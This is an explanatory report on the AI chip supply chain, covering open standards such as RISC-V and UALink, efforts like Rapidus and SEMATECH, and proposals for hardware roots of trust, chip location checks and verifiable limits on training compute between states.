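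In AI accelerators, RISC-V cores mostly handle supporting tasks. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that specialised AI chips, including Nvidia's and AMD's, typically use their makers' own instruction sets. Nvidia puts between 10 and 40 small RISC-V cores in each of its GPUs to manage functions such as power and security, but customers' models run on Nvidia's proprietary design. Meta's in-house accelerator uses RISC-V cores to direct its arithmetic units. The American company Tenstorrent builds its accelerators around hundreds of small RISC-V cores, with open software, but sells far fewer chips than Nvidia.

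The instruction set matters more for the general-purpose processor that feeds data to the accelerators. Alibaba launched a 5-nanometre RISC-V processor, the XuanTie C950, in March 2026, according to Judy. Nvidia said in 2025 that it would make CUDA work with RISC-V processors in that role. A buyer could then do without Intel and Arm but would still buy Nvidia's accelerators.

### Europe's DARE project

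The European Union has paid for several attempts to design its own supercomputer processors. One of the earlier attempts led to Rhea1, a processor with 80 Arm cores that the French company SiPearl designed and TSMC makes. The chip was meant to make Europe more independent, but it still relied on a British licence and a Taiwanese factory.

DARE, short for Digital Autonomy with RISC-V in Europe, aims to give European companies ownership of chip designs that no foreign licensor can withdraw. It began in March 2025 with 38 partners, a budget of €240 million and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center as coordinator. It initially planned to develop three chiplets, small chips that a manufacturer combines in one package: a general-purpose processor, an accelerator for scientific computing and an accelerator for running AI models.

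Someone will still have to make the chips. No European-owned foundry offers a leading-edge process, and TSMC's joint factory in Dresden will use much older ones. The European Union is also funding shared pilot lines, where companies can try out new manufacturing steps before buying their own equipment. The most advanced, at the Belgian research centre imec, has a budget of €2.5 billion from public and private sources. A pilot line can show that a process works, but it makes far too few chips to supply anyone. In 2025, TSMC spent roughly as much on factories and equipment every two or three days as DARE's entire budget.

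### Congress and Chinese use of RISC-V

RISC-V International, the non-profit that maintains the standard, moved from the United States to Switzerland in March 2020. Huawei and other Chinese companies were members, and the organisation worried that working with them might breach US sanctions, according to ITIF's *The US China Tech Conflict Fractures Global Technical Standards* (2024).

Members of Congress from both parties began calling for restrictions in 2023. Mike Gallagher, then chair of the House committee on China, wanted Americans to need an export licence before working with Chinese organisations on RISC-V, according to The Standard's *US China tech war RISC V chip technology emerges as new battleground*. That November he and 17 colleagues wrote to the Commerce Secretary, calling Western dominance of chip design a chokepoint that the United States had used against China (House Select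 Committee on the CCP, *Letter to Secretary Raimondo on Safeguarding American Chip Design*, 2023). They wanted Americans and their allies to keep collaborating openly while "ensuring the PRC is unable to benefit from that work".

The two parts of that request conflict, because anyone can read a published standard. The Commerce Department replied the following April that it was reviewing the risks (Free Malaysia Today, *US reviews risks of China's use of RISC-V chip technology*, 2024). It also said it would take care not to harm American companies in the groups that develop the standard (South China Morning Post, *US is reviewing risks of China's use of open-source RISC-V chip technology*).

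ITIF, a Washington think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects that no specific incident prompted the lawmakers' concern. That is a weak reply to people worried about losing leverage in the future. ITIF argues more convincingly that China supports RISC-V because it fears being cut off, so threatening to cut it off gives it another reason to invest.

According to CSET, the US government cannot stop a Swiss organisation from publishing standards or admitting Chinese members. It could forbid Americans to take part, but Chinese engineers would probably carry on without them and have more say over the result. Similarly, restrictions on Huawei in 2019 drove American companies out of telecoms standards meetings until the government wrote an exception. CSET also notes that US chip controls apply mainly to specialised AI chips, for which RISC-V is not essential. It expects RISC-V to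 matter more if general-purpose processors become fast enough for the controls to cover them.

Judy, a Republican state legislator in Indiana, had accepted most of this by July 2026. He wants to require licences for fast finished RISC-V chips but not for the standard, and to keep sanctioned Chinese companies off RISC-V International's board. Controlling finished chips is more practical than controlling the standard, but it would do little about chips that Alibaba designs and sells inside China, where the effective limit is SMIC's output.

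### Why accelerators need fast links

A model that is too big for one accelerator has to run on several, which must exchange results throughout the calculation. In one common method, each chip holds a slice of every layer. The chips work on their slices at the same time, then add up their partial results, usually twice per layer, before any of them can continue.

Eight Nvidia B300s need at least 0.625 milliseconds to read GLM-5.2's active weights once, which gives the limit of 1,600 tokens a second in the last section. If the model has 60 layers and the chips exchange results twice per layer, each token requires 120 exchanges. At 2 microseconds each, the exchanges add 0.24 milliseconds and lower the limit to about 1,160 tokens a second. At 10 microseconds each, they lower it to about 550. The layer count and delays are invented, and a host serving many users at once can hide some of the waiting,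 but slow links can still leave expensive chips idle.

Nvidia has connected its own accelerators with NVLink since 2016. Its rivals founded the UALink Consortium in 2024 to create a shared alternative. The consortium's *UALink 1.0 White Paper v3* (2025) lists AMD, Intel, Google, Amazon's cloud business, Microsoft, Meta, Apple and Alibaba among its promoters, and more than 70 other members support the standard. Most of these companies would otherwise have had to develop a link alone or buy everything from Nvidia.

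Version 1.0 of the UALink standard, from April 2025, lets an accelerator read and write another accelerator's memory directly. It allows up to 1,024 accelerators in one group, with 200 gigabits a second on each lane of a connection, according to the UALink Consortium's *Specifications* page.

### The first UALink products

AMD's Helios, the best-known system to use UALink, connects 72 accelerators in one rack. Together they have 31 terabytes of fast memory, enough to hold almost 20 copies of Kimi K3. ITPro's *AMD Advancing AI 2026* (2026) reported in July that Helios was in production and that companies including OpenAI, Meta, Oracle and Microsoft were deploying it or had promised to.

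The first Helios racks send UALink's messages over Ethernet, the standard technology for computer networks. Tom's Hardware suspects that switches built for UALink were not ready (*AMD's Helios MI455X AI platform breaks cover, initial systems use UALink-over-Ethernet interconnects*, 2026). On paper, the racks match the total link speed of Nvidia's competing system, at 260 terabytes a second. But Ethernet was not designed for this job and may add delays, which matter most when all 72 chips have to work in step. AMD also plans a version with true UALink connections. Tom's Hardware questions how many customers will use it, since they rarely upgrade installed racks and AMD's next generation is due in 2027.

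AMD's Helios rack, the most prominent product of the open UALink standard, depends on a private adaptation of it, UALink over Ethernet. No specification for this adaptation was public in August, according to マイナビニュース's *Instinct MI455Xを束ねるラックスケールAI基盤「AMD Helios」を読み解く* (2026), so another company could not yet build an accelerator and be sure that it would work in the rack.

AMD could use Ethernet switch chips that other companies already make, whereas Nvidia had to design its own NVLink switches. Analysts quoted in 聯合新聞網's *AMD Helios 啟動量產 智邦、貿聯、台燿迎新商機* (2026) say that Helios uses twelve of Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 chips. In principle AMD could change supplier, which is much of what buyers want from a standard. But TSMC makes both Broadcom's switch chips and AMD's accelerators, so the option to change supplier doesn't protect either company from a failure at TSMC.

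### Nvidia's answer

In May 2025, a month after UALink 1.0, Nvidia announced NVLink Fusion, which lets other companies put Nvidia's link in their own processors or accelerators. Qualcomm and Fujitsu were among the first to sign up, and Intel and Arm followed. A cloud company can now design its own accelerator and install it in a rack with Nvidia's switches, cables and cooling, which have already been tested together.

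Nvidia decides who gets an NVLink Fusion licence, and at the launch it required each system to include some Nvidia hardware. A customer can replace the accelerator, the most profitable part of the system, but then depends on Nvidia for the connection. Amazon nevertheless said in December 2025 that its Trainium4 accelerator would support NVLink Fusion. Amazon had helped to found UALink, and it plans to support both.

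Supporting both UALink and NVLink is sensible for Amazon, and it suggests that UALink has been useful even before anyone has sold many UALink switches. Nvidia had kept NVLink almost entirely to itself for nine years and opened it just as a shared alternative arrived. Nobody outside Nvidia can be sure that UALink caused the change. If it did, UALink has benefited even customers who never buy its products, but they might lose that benefit if the consortium failed and Nvidia tightened its terms.

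### SEMATECH and the American recovery

Japanese companies overtook American ones in world chip sales in the mid-1980s. In 1987, fourteen American producers, including Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments, formed a research consortium called SEMATECH. The federal government contributed $100 million a year until 1996 and the members put in a similar amount, each paying about 1% of its chip sales, up to $15 million.

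SEMATECH's members first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but they were competitors and did not want to give away their best methods. SEMATECH soon put more of its money into the American companies that made the members' equipment, because every member could benefit from better machines without revealing how it used them.

*High Tech R&D Subsidies* (Irwin and Klenow, 1996) tests how SEMATECH affected its members' own research spending. Total spending should rise if the consortium committed members to research that would also help their rivals and that they would otherwise have neglected, and fall if it only let them share work that each would have done anyway. Irwin and Klenow compared members with other American chip companies, allowing for differences between firms and years and for the firms' ages. They found that members cut their research spending by around $300 million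 a year.

The result supports the sharing hypothesis, which is a poor argument for the subsidy because companies that can save $300 million by working together have good reason to do so without $100 million from the government. According to Reason's *No Thanks For Sharing*, Klenow thought that SEMATECH was not worth the government's support. The consortium continued without federal money after 1996, which is consistent with his argument.

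But *SEMATECH Revisited*, a study in a National Academies volume, describes the drop in research spending as small and only marginally statistically significant. The drop is also ambiguous, because rivals might have spent less after they stopped duplicating work or because they were competing less hard.

American companies regained the lead in world chip sales in 1993, and supporters of SEMATECH often give it much of the credit. Irwin and Klenow's comparison of members with non-members can't show whether it deserves that credit. They call their results on profits, investment and productivity "much less informative" than those on research, and the comparison would miss part of any benefit from better machines, since both groups could buy them. Other explanations are at least as plausible. Korean companies took memory sales from Japan, Japan's economy slumped after 1990, a trade agreement raised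 the price of Japanese memory, and Intel did very well in microprocessors, where Japan was weak.

SEMATECH had less success in preserving American suppliers of lithography machines, which print the circuits on chips. It supported GCA, once the leading supplier, but GCA closed in 1993. Intel and other chipmakers later paid for American government laboratories to develop extreme ultraviolet lithography, and ASML joined the work in 1999. This joint research helped create a technology that perhaps no single company would have paid for, but it also helped make the industry dependent on ASML.

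### Rapidus

Rapidus, founded in 2022, aims to manufacture chips as well as research them. 凤凰网's *日本Rapidus因AI拉高客户要求推迟尖端芯片量产* (2026) lists its founding shareholders as Toyota, Denso, Sony, NTT, NEC, SoftBank, Kioxia and MUFG Bank. IBM supplied the design of its 2-nanometre transistor, and Rapidus engineers learned to make it at IBM's research site in Albany, New York. Imec has helped the company learn to use extreme ultraviolet machines. The Rapidus factory is in Hokkaido, in northern Japan.

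Rapidus's eight founding companies initially invested only 7.3 billion yen. By June 2026, the Japanese state had provided 2.6 trillion yen, according to TechNews' *Rapidus 拚量產晶片，日本政府加碼投資* (2026). That is more than 350 times the companies' initial investment. Alto Adige's *Giappone, Rapidus rinvia la produzione di massa dei chip AI al 2028* (2026) reports that public funding had reached about 3 trillion yen by December, and that the government was considering a guarantee on another 550 billion yen of loans. Rapidus draws on shared know-how, but Japanese taxpayers carry most of the risk.

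In July 2025 Rapidus showed that its prototype transistors worked. According to Bloomberg's sources, it was supposed to demonstrate working SRAM, the memory inside a processor, by the summer of 2026 but had not done so by November (Tom's Hardware, *Rapidus reportedly struggles to produce working SRAM on its 2nm node*, 2026). The same sources described contamination in the factory's cleanroom.

A working block of memory is much harder to make than a single working transistor. Each bit usually takes six transistors, so a 256-kilobyte block has about 12.6 million. Even if only one transistor in a million were faulty, the block would contain about 13 bad ones. Manufacturers can add spare cells to work around a few faults, but a modern processor has many such blocks.

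Rapidus originally promised mass production in 2027. By the autumn of 2026, its target was the second half of the financial year ending in March 2028. On 3 December it said that only some chips would meet that target and that others would be delayed until the year ending in March 2029 or later, according to CNA's *Japan's Rapidus delays production start for some cutting-edge chips*. The company blamed customers' rising requirements, which had delayed part of its process design kit. Alto Adige, citing the Japanese business newspaper Nikkei, says the delayed chips are high-performance chips for AI, probably the largest orders. TSMC was already making 2-nanometre chips for Apple in the summer of 2026.

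### Why customers hesitate

James (2026), in *Rapidus fab roadmap examined*, counted 60 potential customers for Rapidus in July, but none had committed to a large order. In October, Rapidus announced 17 partners, including Synopsys, that would help customers with their designs. In Khaleej Times' *Japan's $15 billion Rapidus chip bet hinges on winning customers* (2026), an executive at one potential customer said their company already used TSMC and feared it could not go back if it moved to Rapidus and things went wrong.

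A company could also keep TSMC and pay for a second layout, but this is hard to justify commercially. As an invented example, suppose preparing and testing a chip for a second foundry costs $200 million, the chip sells for three years, and there is a 1% chance each year that TSMC stops supplying it. The second layout pays for itself only if it would save the company more than about $6.7 billion when supply stopped ($200 million ÷ 0.03). Few companies sell enough of one chip to save that much. Each company may therefore reasonably rely on TSMC, even when a whole country would be better off if some did not.

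Rapidus may have a better chance with customers that TSMC neglects. Akira Minamikawa, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, says in the Reuters report republished by Khaleej Times that plenty of smaller companies cannot get enough capacity from TSMC. Rapidus would give them another supplier right away, so a contract would be worthwhile even without a disaster.

If Rapidus succeeds, it would be one more supplier that has to enforce any limit on dangerous AI, but it would probably weaken such limits less than SMIC does. Japan, home to the major chipmaking equipment maker Tokyo Electron, already restricts exports of that equipment. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes Japan as one of the allies whose cooperation the Match Act would seek.

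### Shared flaws, slow agreement and collusion

A mistake in a shared design can end up in chips from many companies. In 2024 researchers at CISPA, a German security centre, found a flaw called GhostWrite in the C910, a RISC-V core that Alibaba's chip division had designed and published. The flaw let a program with no special privileges write to any part of the computer's memory. Because the fault was in the circuit, an ordinary update could not repair it, and the only remedy was to switch off the core's vector instructions, which process many numbers at once. The flaw affected chips from several companies with the same core, but not other RISC-V cores.

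A shared core is therefore riskier in this respect than a shared instruction set. But processors with different instruction sets can still share flaws. The Spectre flaws of 2018 affected processors from Intel, AMD and Arm because their designers had independently made them faster in the same way, by having them predict what a program would do next.

Agreeing on a shared standard also takes time. RISC-V's members approved its standard vector instructions only in 2021, after years of drafts. Alibaba had already built the C910 to an earlier draft that was incompatible with the final version, so programs written for the finished standard could not use the chip's vector unit properly. Companies that wait for a standard lose time to a competitor like Nvidia, which can change NVLink whenever it likes. Some of UALink's members are now also backing ESUN, another shared standard that would do a similar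 job over Ethernet. If customers split between the two, each will attract fewer suppliers.

Rivals that meet to agree on standards could also agree on prices. Between 1998 and 2002, several of the largest memory makers, including Samsung and Hynix, fixed the price of DRAM, and American courts fined them a total of more than $700 million. They did not need a standards body to do this, but the same few companies must cooperate on memory design, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell legitimate contacts from illegal ones. A 1984 American law gives joint research ventures like SEMATECH some protection in antitrust cases but does not allow their members to fix prices.

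### If TSMC stopped

If an earthquake or a blockade stopped TSMC's factories in Taiwan, existing chips would keep working. A hospital that ran its own copy of GLM-5.2 would be unaffected at first, and if 5% of its accelerators failed each year, it would still have about 90% of them after two years. Shared software would help immediately by letting companies use whatever accelerators they could still get.

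Without TSMC's factories in Taiwan, Nvidia, AMD, Google, Amazon and Broadcom would lose most of their supply of new accelerators at once. Even Intel had TSMC make its Gaudi 3 accelerator. TSMC's factory in Arizona could continue, and it has made Nvidia chips since 2025, but the first of them had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging. Memory supply would also suffer, because SK hynix relies on TSMC for the bottom layer of its newest high-bandwidth memory stacks, though Samsung can make its own without TSMC.

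Other foundries could replace very little of TSMC's lost output in the first year. Together they have 25% of the market, so even if they all raised output by a fifth, they would make up for about 7% of TSMC's sales. Much of that extra output would come from older processes that are no use for AI.

The RISC-V and UALink specifications would be intact, as would any core designs that companies had saved. Engineers could prepare new layouts for Samsung or Intel, but this might take a year or more for a large chip, and manufacturing would add several months. A company can prepare layouts for two manufacturers in advance. In 2015, Samsung and TSMC both made Apple's A9 phone processor from separate layouts, and Samsung's version was about 8% smaller. Apple sold enough phones to cover the cost of both layouts.

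Foundries can make it easier to have a chip made by more than one company by sharing a process. In 2014 Samsung licensed its 14-nanometre process to GlobalFoundries so that customers could have one layout made by either company. Sharing a process would improve supply resilience more than a free instruction set would, but TSMC has little reason to license its best process to a competitor. GlobalFoundries stopped developing leading processes in 2018 because of the cost.

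Governments could pay designers to keep a tested second layout for a few essential chips, much as they keep oil reserves. At $200 million each, ten layouts would cost about $2 billion, compared with the $15 billion Japan has spent on research and development at Rapidus. The layouts would go out of date within a few years and would be useless unless another foundry had agreed in advance to reserve capacity for the chips.

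## Open security hardware and proposals for verifiable chips

AMD and Nvidia compete over accelerators and the links between them, but they have worked with Google and Microsoft to design and publish a root of trust for their chips. This small circuit checks which software a chip has started and lets people confirm the result remotely. Some researchers want to build on roots of trust so that governments could check where AI chips are and how much training they have done, even in a rival country's data centres.

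### How a root of trust works

A server loads several programs in turn when it starts, and an intruder could have altered any of them. Asking the software whether it is genuine is no use, because altered software can give the same answer. The check has to start from something certain and build up from there, as Google's *Fabrication begins for production OpenTitan silicon* (2025) explains. A typical design works like this:

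1. The first program to run is one that the manufacturer fixed permanently in the circuit. It computes the hash of the next program before starting it.
2. Each later program does the same for the one after it. The chip records the hashes in a register that software cannot simply overwrite.
3. A customer who wants to check the chip sends it a random number. The chip signs that number and the register's value with a private key that never leaves the chip.
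4. The customer checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the value with the one that approved software would produce.

In the second step, the chip joins each new hash to the register's old value and hashes the two together:

new value = hash(old value, hash of the next program)

Changing any program, or the order in which the programs start, therefore changes the final value. The random number stops an intruder from replaying an answer recorded before the attack. Engineers call this exchange attestation. Like the hash of a model file, it identifies the software but does not show that it is harmless.

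### Caliptra and OpenTitan

The shared design is called Caliptra, and its four founding developers announced it through the Open Compute Project, an industry group for data-centre hardware. They publish the specification, the circuit description and the firmware, and any company may build the design into a processor, an accelerator or a storage device. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), a presentation from the body that maintains the design, the four founders settle major technical questions by a three-quarters vote, so Nvidia alone cannot block a change that the other three want.

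The first version of Caliptra dealt with a chip's identity and its software measurements. *Caliptra 2.1*, a Microsoft post by Bryankel (2025), describes the October 2025 version as a complete security subsystem with better key management and cryptography meant to withstand quantum computers. Intel and Marvell were also presenting work related to the project by October 2026, as the CHIPS Alliance (2026) programme shows.

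It is harder to say which products contain Caliptra. Its specification, from CHIPS Alliance, describes commitments to put it in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. ABI Research's *How Open-Source Frameworks Are Quietly Displacing Proprietary Security IP Blocks* says that cloud companies increasingly use it. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* says that engineers told the research firm early on that Microsoft and Google would demand it from their suppliers. A buyer could not use these plans and general claims to find out whether a particular chip has Caliptra.

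Google and its partners spent seven years developing OpenTitan, which is easier to find in shops than Caliptra. The first version of OpenTitan is a separate security chip, whereas Caliptra is a block inside a larger chip. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) announced in March that Chromebook laptops on sale contained OpenTitan chips made by Nuvoton. The first models were the Dell Chromebook 11 CC11260 and its 2-in-1 version, according to TechRadar's *Chromebooks and data centers today, Pixel and more tomorrow*. lowRISC's *OpenTitan ships in Chromebooks* reports that Google also expected to put OpenTitan in its data centres later in 2026, and that Caliptra reuses some of OpenTitan's circuits.

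### Why publish a security design

Axiado, which sells products containing Caliptra, calls it an application of Kerckhoffs's principle, the nineteenth-century rule that a cryptographic system should remain secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. A manufacturer can replace a stolen key, but it cannot change the design of a million chips after somebody has reverse-engineered one.

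Companies that buy chips from each other have a further reason to want open security hardware. Microsoft rents out AMD and Nvidia chips, so its customers have to trust hardware that Microsoft did not design. If the root of trust is published, Microsoft can inspect the design, and Nvidia's rivals have a strong incentive to look for flaws in it. In the Open Compute Project's *Cloud security integrating trust into every chip*, a Google engineer says the aim is for the community to harden one block that everybody can trust.

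However, a flaw like GhostWrite would affect every chip with the same block. Publishing a design also doesn't change who holds the keys. Nvidia's monitoring service checks GPUs against Nvidia's own certificates, according to ServerNews' *NVIDIA представила платформу Fleet Intelligence для мониторинга парка ИИ-ускорителей*, so even a customer who had read the full design would rely on Nvidia to confirm which chips are genuine.

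### Checking where a chip is

A signing key makes it possible to estimate a chip's location. A trusted server, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number and times the signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so

greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

If a chip answers a landmark in Singapore within 6 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometres away. A chip in southern China, roughly 2,000 kilometres away, would need about 20 milliseconds. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away but cannot make it seem closer. However, the owner could cheat by extracting the chip's key and putting it in a computer in Singapore, so the check depends on how well the key is protected.

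Nvidia confirmed in December 2025 that it had built location-checking software, which infers a chip's country from the delay in reaching Nvidia's servers (Business Standard's *Nvidia builds location-check tech to curb smuggling of restricted AI chips*). The software became part of Fleet Intelligence, a free service that also monitors heat, power and faults. In May 2026, Nvidia made the service generally available and published the code of the program that customers install, so customers can see what data the program sends (NVIDIA, 2026). Each GPU signs its data with a certificate from the factory, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026).

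Customers could at first decline to install Nvidia's monitoring software, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, doubted that it would do much against smuggling. In November 2026 Nvidia reportedly made the software a condition of official partner status in Southeast Asia (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*). On 30 November it extended the requirement to all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out accelerators) outside the United States. Huang was due to testify to the Senate about export controls three days later (IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*).

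Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs, and Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia has not disclosed any penalties. If a smuggler removes a chip and runs it without the Fleet Intelligence software, the chip disappears from the records. That would give an inspector a reason to visit but would not reveal where the chip had gone. A chip's location also does not show who is renting it.

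### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, one of the measures cleared for the defence bill, would make such checks mandatory. The Commerce Department would have to require either location tracking or inventory monitoring, according to Eastland. Chip makers would also have to report credible signs that their products had been diverted (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*).

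The text that a House committee passed in March 2026 lets the department choose among software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, including periodic audits. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that smugglers can prepare for an audit if they know when it is coming, and argues for random visits instead. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. The department could fix the problem in its rules, and the text gives it up to a year to impose the requirement.

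The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" that same month. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, Nvidia's representatives privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The industry's claim has become hard to defend for the newest chips because Nvidia now requires its own tracking software abroad, but it may still hold for some makers and methods.

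### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

Location is the easiest thing to verify. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a much more ambitious system, which they wrote up for the British research agency ARIA. It has two main components:

- A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the outside world. It can read the data going in and out, encrypt it, and sign statements about the work. OpenTitan or Caliptra could be a starting point for its design.
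- A secure enclosure surrounds both chips. If somebody tries to open it, it erases their keys. It could also destroy the accelerator by blowing tiny fuses.

The design would be fully open because two hostile governments would have to trust it. They could use it only to verify claims, or they could load rules that the processor enforces, such as a ban on training runs above a certain size.

The same hardware could guard a model's weights. A developer would encrypt them so that only approved devices could decrypt them and run the model, and only with its safeguards in place. A foreign customer could then keep a working copy but could not copy it elsewhere or fine-tune away its refusals. Petrie and colleagues suggest that this access could be irrevocable. If this worked, a hospital would be safe from a shutdown like Anthropic's in June and the developer would keep its safeguards, a combination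 that no open-weight or closed model offers today.

### Two states and a limit on training

Suppose states A and B agree not to train any model with more than 10²⁶ operations. The numbers here are invented. State A has 100,000 accelerators that each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, so in 30 days they can perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶, enough for two forbidden runs. State B wants proof that state A has done no such run, but state A does not want to reveal how it builds its models.

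Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to every result it passes on, recording how many operations went into that result. When several chips contribute to one result, the next processor adds up their receipts. A finished model therefore has a receipt covering every operation since training began from random weights. The processors can then reduce this receipt to a single signed statement that the total was below 10²⁶ operations.

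State A could still have trained another model and kept quiet about it. To rule that out, its processors also account for everything else the chips did:

| Use of state A's chips over 30 days | Operations (× 10²⁵) |
|---|---|
| Largest declared training run | 8 |
| Answering users' requests | 12 |
| Idle time, as unused capacity | 5 |
| Unexplained | 0.9 |
| Total capacity | 25.9 |

The unexplained work is less than a tenth of the limit, so it can't conceal a forbidden run. State B needs to see only a signed statement that no run broke the limit and that the amount of unexplained work was small. But if the same amount goes unexplained every month, it adds up to a forbidden run after about 11 months, so the states would have to keep a running total.

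State B also has to know that state A has only 100,000 chips. Petrie and colleagues propose having inspectors monitor the relevant chip factories and keeping an international register of powerful chips. The small number of advanced foundries makes this easier, but China would have to admit inspectors to SMIC and the United States to Intel.

State A might also try to split a large model into separately trained parts and declare each part as a small model. Petrie and colleagues expect this to produce a worse model and would set the limit low enough to account for it. State A could also hide computation in the training data, for instance by having an undeclared model write the data. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is solvable but have not solved it. Some dangers would not appear in the receipts, because a model searching for flaws in software performs the same operations whether its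 user wants to repair them or exploit them.

In Petrie and colleagues' simple model, such an agreement could be stable if both states think an uncontrolled race has at least a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe, and if fast detection keeps a cheater's chance of winning to 75% or less. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the third part of the proposal, lists the model's all-or-nothing actions and outcomes among its limitations, so the percentages are a rough guide at best.

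### Does the chip match the published design?

State B can read the whole design of the guarantee processor, but it still needs to trust that the chip in state A's data centre matches that design. Somebody could have changed the circuit at the factory, and attestation would not reveal this, because it measures software and an altered circuit can sign false measurements.

Inspectors could pick chips at random, take them apart and compare the circuits with the design. If a fraction f of the chips have an alteration and inspectors examine n of them, the chance of missing them all is

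(1 − f)ⁿ

If 1% of chips are altered, examining 300 gives about a 95% chance of finding at least one, assuming that inspectors recognise the alteration. In the example, 1% of state A's 100,000 chips is 1,000, which would need more than three years to complete a forbidden run. Sampling therefore works well against secret training, which takes many chips, but poorly against spying, for which one altered chip in the right server may be enough. If only ten chips were altered, 300 inspections would miss all of them 97% of the time.

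Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose two other defences. The guarantee processor could be a chip that users configure after manufacture, so a saboteur at the factory would not know which part to alter. Or each device could carry processors from three manufacturers and follow the majority. Both defences are easier for a small guarantee processor than for an accelerator, whose design its maker will probably keep secret.

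Work on finished chips has begun, mostly for commercial reasons. *OpenTitan Silicon Evaluation*, from the German institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes a detailed laboratory security evaluation of manufactured OpenTitan chips. At a US standards agency's session in January 2026, Google and Microsoft engineers said that cloud companies must verify that their hardware is authentic but cannot do it alone. IBM presented a way to check chips without destroying them, using data from their manufacture (Andersen, Eilertson and colleagues, 2026, *Chip Traceability Viewpoint*). None of this work has yet produced a method that two hostile governments have accepted.

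### Physical access and older chips

A data-centre owner who wants to cheat has physical access to the chips, and has time, privacy and laboratory equipment. Researchers have repeatedly defeated the security features of commercial processors under such conditions, and sometimes without touching the machine. Petrie and Aarne note that Nvidia does not claim that its confidential computing, which protects data while a chip is using it, can withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

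Stronger enclosures exist for the small devices that banks and governments use to store cryptographic keys. According to Petrie and Aarne, only four products had the highest rating under the main American standard as of April 2025, and it was not publicly known whether those could resist an attack by a state. An accelerator is harder to enclose because it produces far more heat and needs fast connections.

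For verification alone, the enclosure only has to show that somebody has opened it. Seals and cameras like those nuclear inspectors use might be enough, since to cheat, an owner would have to tamper with thousands of devices without leaving a trace. Enforcing a rule is harder because once the owner no longer cares about getting caught, the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can bypass the enclosure.

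Existing chips are another obstacle. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a manufacturer would need one to four years to add the hardware to its designs. Older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to stop mattering for frontier training. Petrie and Aarne had wanted the system ready by 2027, but if manufacturers started in January of that year, the process would finish between late 2030 and late 2034.

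Replacing the network card, through which data passes between servers, would be quicker. Amazon already fits its own cards to some Nvidia systems, so another company could supply one that also acts as a guarantee processor. New firmware could be faster still but would inherit the chip's existing weaknesses. Older chips also limit Fleet Intelligence, which runs on Nvidia's Hopper generation but provides cryptographic attestation only for the two newer generations, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip that the US government allows into China, is a Hopper chip and therefore lacks this attestation.

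The full system remains a proposal. Petrie and Aarne mention one prototype, which measures an accelerator's power use to check what kind of work it is doing. Two companies, Mithril Security and EQTY Lab, were developing signed records of training with existing hardware. No government is publicly known to have tested a training limit this way with another state. The closest step to official use is Nvidia's plan to show American auditors where its chips are.

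### Surveillance and exclusion

China summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over American proposals to track exported chips, according to the Taipei Times (2025). Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors or kill switches, and that adding them would help hackers. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025) explains that the version of the bill then before Congress required location checks but not kill switches. A foreign customer may still worry that location checks will lead to kill switches, since Washington could demand more once the hardware was in place.

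An open design answers part of Nvidia's objection, because outsiders can look for hidden functions, but it doesn't remove the risk from a control that everyone knows about. Under one option in the proposal, a chip stops working unless it receives a new licence or firmware update every few months. Whoever signs these could shut down a country's data centres by withholding them. This would raise c, as defined in the first section, because one dispute or one stolen signing key could stop chips from every manufacturer that had adopted the system. A location rule carries a similar risk if a chip must hear from a landmark before it will run.

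Petrie and colleagues suggest several protections. Rule changes could require signatures from several states, chips could contact landmarks anonymously, and permanent basic rights could keep small clusters and approved models running after a licence expired. But a bug in those permanent rights would be very hard to correct, and states that could veto new rules might also delay security fixes.

The safest design for supply would only verify how chips are used and leave punishment to governments. An owner could refuse to prove anything and keep using the chips, but the other state would at least know about the refusal. This design could not stop a dangerous training run already under way, and that ability is the main attraction of enforcement for people who fear losing control of AI. It would also suit a country like China better, because joining would not give the US government a way to disable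 the chips in Chinese hospitals.
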